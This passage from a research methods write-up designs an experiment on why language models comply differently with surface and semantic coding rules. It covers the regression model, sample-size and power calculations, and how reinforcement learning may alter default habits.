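"Semantic" is 1 for a semantic rule and 0 for a surface rule, and "late" is 1 when the orders function comes last. "Habit" is the log-odds of the compliant form at the same position in the uninstructed outputs. It is zero for a rule the model follows half the time without being asked, positive for one it follows more often, and negative for one it follows less often. The last two terms are interactions that show whether habit and position each matter more for semantic rules than for surface rules.

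| Explanation | Semantic (*b*₁) | Habit (*b*₂) | Late (*b*₃) | Semantic × habit (*b*₄) | Semantic × late (*b*₅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-local checkability | Negative | No prediction | 0 | 0 or positive | 0 |
| Default habits | 0 | Up to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training rewards | Negative if training favoured surface rules | No prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention dilution | 0 | No prediction | Negative | 0 | Negative if it causes the gap |
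| Vagueness and difficulty | 0, because the rules are matched | No prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The habit coefficient measures how much of the default survives the instruction. It is 1 if the instruction shifts the default by a fixed amount and 0 if the model can set its habits aside completely. Rana's figures for banned words imply a coefficient of roughly 0.6 when calculated from the midpoints of the lowest and highest probability ranges.

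The interaction between a rule's form (surface or semantic) and the model's habits helps show how visible violations affect compliance. If a visible violation only strengthens the model's tendency to comply, the interaction should be zero. If it lets the model override any habit, habits should matter only for semantic rules, and the interaction should be positive.

The token-local checkability and training-reward explanations both predict a negative *b*₁ within one model. Running the experiment on checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning would distinguish them, because only the reward explanation predicts that *b*₁ becomes more negative when training rewards only surface rules. If *b*₁ is close to zero at every checkpoint, neither explanation is needed for these rules, and the gaps in ordinary benchmarks more likely come from defaults, vagueness or difficulty.

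The regression uses log-odds because percentages can make two independent effects look like an interaction. For example, an instruction might raise the log-odds of compliance by 8 for surface rules and by 4 for semantic ones. Without the instruction, the model might follow rules that match its defaults 90% of the time and rules that oppose them 1% of the time.

| | Matching rule | Opposed rule |
|---|---|---|
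| Surface (push of 8) | 99.996% | 97% |
| Semantic (push of 4) | 99.8% | 36% |

The difference between surface and semantic rules is the same in both columns when measured in log-odds, but it is 0.2 percentage points for matching rules and 61 percentage points for opposed ones.

### How many outputs and rules would it need?

Suppose the experiment should be able to tell 90% compliance from 80%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that a real difference of this size would produce a statistically significant result four times out of five. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent outputs needed in each cell is:

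*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196

About 200 outputs per cell are therefore enough for that comparison. The eight cells need 1,600, and the uninstructed runs add another 400.

Detecting an interaction takes more data because random error from four cells contributes to the estimate. If compliance is 90% for surface rules in both positions but falls from 90% to 80% for semantic ones, detecting the difference between the two trends takes about 340 outputs per cell. Small differences near 100% require even more data. Distinguishing 99% from 98% takes about 2,300 outputs per cell, although the change in log-odds is almost as large as between 90% and 80%. Researchers can therefore learn more from strongly opposed rules than from rules that models nearly always follow.

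The formula assumes independent outputs, but functions from one session tend to succeed or fail together. If a study scores *m* functions per session and *r* is the correlation between functions in the same session, it needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many functions. With 15 functions per session and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 5.2, so the study needs about 1,040 functions from 70 sessions instead of 200 independent outputs. Treating the functions as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

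Correlation can help when comparing early and late functions in the same session, because differences between sessions cancel out. The orders experiment as described doesn't gain this advantage because it uses separate outputs for the two positions. Placing a similar target function at both ends of each file would provide this advantage, but the first function might then influence the second.

McMillan accounted for correlation within sessions and tasks by giving each session and task its own baseline in the regression. In simulations, 50 sessions per condition gave 70% to 99% power to detect a 10-point change, depending on the factor. The tasks' baseline log-odds had a standard deviation of about 0.56, and a difference of that size is enough to move compliance from 80% to 87%. Every cell should therefore use the same tasks, or differences between tasks could be mistaken for effects of the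 rules.

The small number of rules is a greater limitation. The experiment has two naming rules and two mutation rules, so it compares naming with mutation, not surface constraints with semantic ones in general. Voria and colleagues studied real instruction files and found that agents tended to follow a given rule either consistently or never, so much of the variation is between rules. Collecting more outputs for the same four rules can't reduce the uncertainty caused by that variation.

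A general answer would require testing many rules of each kind. Suppose that, after we account for habits, the log-odds of compliance vary across rules of the same kind with a standard deviation of 1. Detecting a gap equivalent to 90% against 80% compliance would then take roughly 24 surface rules and 24 semantic ones. With that many rules, each would need far fewer than 200 outputs. The surface rules could cover imports, required constructs and file layout, and the semantic ones could cover return values, error handling and the order of operations.

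### How the causes combine

All four explanations can be true at once. In the log-odds model, default habits set the starting log-odds, while token-local checkability, training and attention dilution all affect how far the instruction shifts them.

These effects can be mistaken for one another. If dilution reduced the push from 6 to 4 for every rule, compliance would barely change for a rule the model follows 90% of the time unasked, but would drop from 80% to 36% for a rule it follows 1% of the time unasked. Instructions would then seem to weaken only when they go against the model's habits.

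Reinforcement learning is a further complication because it can change a model's defaults. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), researchers pretrained models from scratch on datasets that presented solutions in different formats, then used reinforcement learning on grade-school maths problems. The models quickly came to use mostly one dataset's format. A stronger penalty for departing from the pretrained model preserved some variety.

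If training on coding tasks has a similar effect, rewarding code that passes its tests could strengthen a naming habit without scoring names. Suppose a model's uninstructed rate of camelCase in Python falls from 1% to 0.1% during training. With a constant push of 4, compliance with a camelCase rule would drop from 36% to 5%. The model would appear to have become worse at following instructions, although only its habit had changed. The push would have to grow by 2.3 to keep compliance at 36%. A comparison between checkpoints therefore has to measure the uninstructed rate at both.

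The direction of the change may depend on the training mix. *Select and Improve* (2026) studied models that had learned two reasoning patterns, each suited to a different kind of problem. After reinforcement learning, the share of outputs using one pattern closely matched the share of training problems that suited it. Training had taught the models which pattern to use for which problem. Similarly, training on coding prompts that request many styles might teach a model to follow the requested style, whereas training on prompts that never mention style might strengthen one default style.

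Habits from different training stages may also differ in how long they last. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a small model whose original output style was replaced during fine-tuning but re-emerged after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A model fine-tuned to write camelCase in Python could likewise return to snake_case during later training, even if nothing in that training opposed camelCase.

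How much reinforcement learning can improve compliance with semantic constraints also depends on what the model could already do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the view that this training mainly makes a model succeed more often at things it already does occasionally. In support of this view, models without the training often catch up when allowed many attempts. Peng and colleagues saw room for such gains in instruction following. Before they applied reinforcement learning, models scored over 20% higher on IFEval with 64 attempts than with one.

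*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) provides a counterexample from a controlled study. Its models developed reasoning strategies that they hadn't fully learned in pretraining, although they needed the right components from pretraining to do so. Similarly, a model that already knows how to store a payment record and check whether one exists might learn to combine those steps to make the orders function safe to repeat.

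A researcher comparing checkpoints could therefore sample many outputs from the earlier one, with the rule stated. If a few already make the function safe to repeat, later improvement could mean only that training made those solutions more common. If none do, even in thousands of attempts, the model may have gained a skill it previously lacked. In that case, better compliance would be evidence about how difficult the rule is to follow, as well as about what training rewarded.
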